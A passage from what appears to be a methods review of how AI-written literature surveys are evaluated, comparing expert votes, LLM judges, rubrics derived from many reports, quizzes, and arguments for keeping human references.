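Experts agreed well about overall usefulness, much better than the safety researchers did about proposals. They agreed much less about research suggestions, where the human lead was largest. Zhao and colleagues write that experts agreed more than LLM judges on structure and research suggestions, but their figures show the reverse. All five agreement figures for experts are multiples of 1/36, so they may come from as few as 36 comparisons.

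The size of the human lead is also uncertain. According to the ratings, GPT-5.2 should beat a human draft about 22% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than once in a thousand matches. An overall rate of 23% is then possible only if human drafts mostly faced the strongest system. Otherwise, the ratings exaggerate the gaps.

Two systems with a process designed for research or survey writing came closer to the human drafts. On a subset of the topics, Open Deep Research trailed the human drafts by 80 points overall but only 12 on structure, so AI systems don't inevitably structure drafts poorly. All of these systems date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Zhao and colleagues don't explain where the human drafts came from. If they are the well-cited surveys that supplied the topics, some experts may have recognized them.

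### An LLM judge that ranks human drafts near the bottom

*LitReview Arena* also provides the missing evidence on whether LLM judges favor machine prose, because experts and LLM judges compared the same kinds of drafts. The experts ranked the human drafts first, while Qwen3-235B, an open model used as a judge, ranked them eighth of ten for overall usefulness, with a rating of 310 against 2,490 for GPT-5.2's drafts.

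Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.47 between this judge and the experts. The published ratings give 0.64, which may differ because the judge was given only 500 of the matches. Excluding the human drafts raises the correlation to 0.97. The judge therefore ranked the nine AI systems almost exactly as the experts did and badly misranked only the human drafts. A developer could have used it to choose between AI systems, but not to find out whether any of them wrote as well as people.

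Given the same simple instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Qwen, reaching correlations of 0.77 and 0.81 for overall usefulness. Zhao and colleagues also built LitJudge, which shows the judge earlier expert decisions on similar drafts, along with research gaps taken from human-written drafts. LitJudge raised the correlations to 0.95 for GPT-5.4, 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.79 for Qwen. Showing Qwen the same number of random examples raised its correlation only to 0.63.

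LitJudge may have worked partly by teaching the judges to prefer human writing. Its examples include text from human drafts, and moving the human drafts from eighth place to first would by itself correct most of Qwen's error. Reporting the correlations without human drafts would show whether LitJudge also improved comparisons between AI systems. LitJudge still uses references, but it replaces one human survey on the same topic with pieces of several others.

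Recorded votes also can't score a new system, because the experts never saw its drafts. Its developer has to recruit experts again or rely on a judge. The votes are then most useful for testing the judge. A benchmark built on recorded votes also has to add new drafts as systems improve.

### Criteria from many expert reports

A rubric can be reused for any number of systems, but criteria taken from one expert or one reference survey may be arbitrary. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derived criteria from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports by 64 institutions. It sorted the reports into 99 types, such as analyses of oil and gas producers, and used language models to identify the questions that recur across reports of the same type.

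For an oil company, one such question is what advantage it has over its competitors and whether that advantage can last. A good answer has to compare the company with named competitors, not with an industry average. Separate yes-or-no checks cover whether the report names the competitors and whether it gives comparable figures. There are 921 questions and 8,160 checks in total.

The method could also work for survey papers. Suppose someone collects surveys on recycling batteries, solar panels and magnets, and most of them compare the cost of recycling with the cost of mining. A criterion based on this pattern would require a new battery survey to make the same comparison, but not to reach a particular conclusion.

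Wang and colleagues then tested how much depends on the choice of reports. In the median type, a single report addressed only 54% of the questions. They ranked ten AI research agents on all the questions, then again using only questions that a few randomly chosen reports had addressed:

| Reports per type | Average share of questions covered | Tau with the full ranking | Tau for equally many random questions | Draws in which the top agent changed |
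|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 24% |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0% |

Using fewer questions makes any ranking less stable, but one report did worse than an equally long list of random questions, so its choice of topics also affected the ranking. This is the closest available evidence on the effect of changing the reference for a long document, and it suggests that a single expert text is a poor basis for ranking systems of similar quality.

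The effect was larger when the questions came from the same report as the task, as in benchmarks that build both from one survey. Tau fell to 0.60, and the agents' scores rose by 10.5 points out of 100. Part of the rise came from a higher share of common questions, which the agents answered better. The task's wording may also have steered the agents towards the topics in that report.

These experiments are limited because Wang and colleagues selected questions from the finished list instead of deriving a new rubric from each report. A rubric written from a single report might contain other questions, including good ones left off the list because too few reports address them.

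### Deleting an analysis and padding a report

*RubricAtlas* also tests whether a criterion responds to the right content. In 30 reports, Wang and colleagues deleted every passage that answered a chosen question. The average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one LLM judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores for questions that didn't rely on the deleted passages changed about as little as when the judges scored the same report twice.

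The average hides cases where the score stayed the same or rose after the answer was removed. One judge lowered the score for 20 of the 27 questions in the analysis, and the other for 22. Making reports 40% longer with irrelevant or repeated text didn't detectably raise their scores, but with 30 reports the test could only rule out gains above about three points. It also didn't cover wordy text that stays on topic, which is more realistic.

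The two judges agreed on 85% of the yes-or-no checks, with a kappa of 0.71, and their rankings of the agents had a tau of 0.87. Human confirmation is more limited, with one of the researchers, a finance student, checking 300 decisions without seeing the judges' answers. The student agreed with one judge 74% of the time and with the other 72%. The researchers deliberately included many decisions on which the judges disagreed, so these agreement rates are probably lower than they would be for typical decisions.

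A more serious limitation is that the checks only test whether an analysis is present, so a report that compares an oil company with unsuitable competitors can get full marks. Wang and colleagues tried to assess the quality of the arguments separately, using ten general rules about faults such as overstated causes. The median kappa between the judges was only 0.16, so they keep these results out of the main score.

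Frequent questions aren't necessarily important either. As with multiple references, combining many texts removes individual writers' quirks but keeps habits common across the field.

### Can a reader find the answers?

Quizzes test what someone could learn from a survey. Sun and colleagues had a language model answer questions from generated surveys. The model had to report when a survey contained no answer, and an answer without enough support from the survey scored zero. A quiz score is closer to what readers want than a fluency score, and a survey can pass without resembling any particular human text.

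The 22 general questions apply to any topic. Ten easy ones cover definitions, categories and history; eight harder ones cover algorithms, practical use and performance; and four cover future research. The other questions are specific to each topic and come from existing human-written surveys.

OpenAI Deep Research had the highest win rate of the four systems in five of the seven categories of general questions, including 78% for history and 68% for algorithms. Sun and colleagues don't say what the systems were compared with, but it was presumably the human survey. If so, the tool gave better answers than people in every category except performance. But it scored only 1.97 out of 10 on the topic-specific questions.

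The origin of the questions probably explains much of this difference. One topic-specific question asks how the tiles and pixels in a method for rendering 3D scenes relate to the way graphics chips organize their work. Sun and colleagues treat the missing answer as evidence that generated surveys don't connect ideas across fields. That may be true, but the question exists because one human author happened to make this connection. Another good survey might make a different one instead.

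Topic-specific quizzes therefore still depend on a human-written reference. Evaluators could measure how much this matters by testing one human survey on questions drawn from another on the same topic. If the second battery survey scored 4 out of 10 on questions from the first, a system that scored 3 would be close to human level. Evaluators could also use only questions that several human surveys answer, just as papers that several surveys cite are a better guide to the core literature than one bibliography.

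General questions avoid this problem but have no answer key. The judge checks only whether the survey supports the answer, so a survey that gives the wrong year for the first lithium-ion battery would do better on a history question than one that gives no date. Quizzes also can't replace tests with human readers, because a language model that searches for passages doesn't have to understand the whole text as a student does.

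### The case for keeping references

Researchers who build metrics that need no reference usually defend them by showing that they correlate well with human ratings. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that this isn't enough. Their argument starts from the fact that such a metric uses the same information as the system it evaluates. For a translation, both have only the original sentence. The metric gives every possible translation a score, so it implicitly defines a best one:

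best output = the text *y* with the highest value of metric(source, *y*)

A system that could find the text a reference-free metric scores highest would get the top score every time. The metric is therefore equivalent to a translation system, and using it means having one model grade another. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that developers can raise scores by searching for outputs the metric rates highly, without improving the translations, that the metric favors systems similar to its own model, and that it penalizes outputs better than its own. A metric with a reference is harder to exploit this way because the system doesn't have the reference when it writes.

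One of their examples is a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for "hangover" also means "tomcat". Prism-src, a metric that scores translations by the probability a translation model assigns them, gave a better score to a version in which the man has "one powerful cat" (−0.4) than to the correct human translation (−1.6).

Deutsch and colleagues found the same pattern in larger tests. For translations from German to English, only one system scored lower than the human translation on Prism-src. Nearly all the summarization systems scored higher than the human summaries on QuestEval, a metric based on questions about the text. They then took the outputs that each metric scored highest and used them as references for BERTScore or a similar metric. The resulting scores had average correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 with the original metrics, so scoring without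 a human reference was roughly the same as scoring against a machine-written one.

COMET-QE, which learned from human ratings of translations, was a partial exception because it was less biased against human text. Deutsch and colleagues used reference-based metrics, not human judges, to show that the high-scoring outputs were mediocre, which leaves a gap in the evidence. They accept that some qualities, such as fluency, can be evaluated without a reference, and they recommend using reference-free scores to diagnose problems but not to measure progress.

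### Does the argument apply to LLM judges?

The first conclusion clearly applies. A developer can have an LLM judge score ten drafts and keep the best, or revise a draft until it scores well. SciSage similarly used the same model to criticize drafts and to score the finished surveys. If the same judge is also used in the final evaluation, a higher score may reflect the judge's scoring tendencies more than a better survey.

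The other two conclusions are less certain. Prism-src's score measures how likely its model would be to write the text. An LLM judge instead answers a question about quality, and it may recognize a good analysis that it couldn't have written, but researchers have to test whether it does. Qwen's low ranking of human drafts is consistent with the argument, while the higher correlations for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the bias varies between models. In *RubricAtlas*, where the judges made narrow yes-or-no decisions, DeepSeek showed no detectable preference for its own reports after allowing for length, although an advantage of up to two points remains possible.

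Human references also offer less protection than they did in 2022. Deutsch and colleagues assumed that human texts were very likely better than machine ones, and that systems should aim to resemble them. Where systems now translate better than the person who wrote the reference, comparing their output to it penalizes improvements, as a weak judge does. Their advice to pay for new references when none exist is also harder to follow for long documents, because one expert report covers only about half of the questions that matter for that type of report.

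References still have an advantage over a judge alone because a person can write them without help from the models under test. Benchmark designers can keep some of this independence without requiring every system to match a human text. They could add a few carefully checked, unlabeled human surveys to the drafts that the judge scores, and have experts compare a sample of the same drafts. If the judge ranks the human surveys much lower than the experts do, as Qwen did, its scores can't show whether a system has reached human level.
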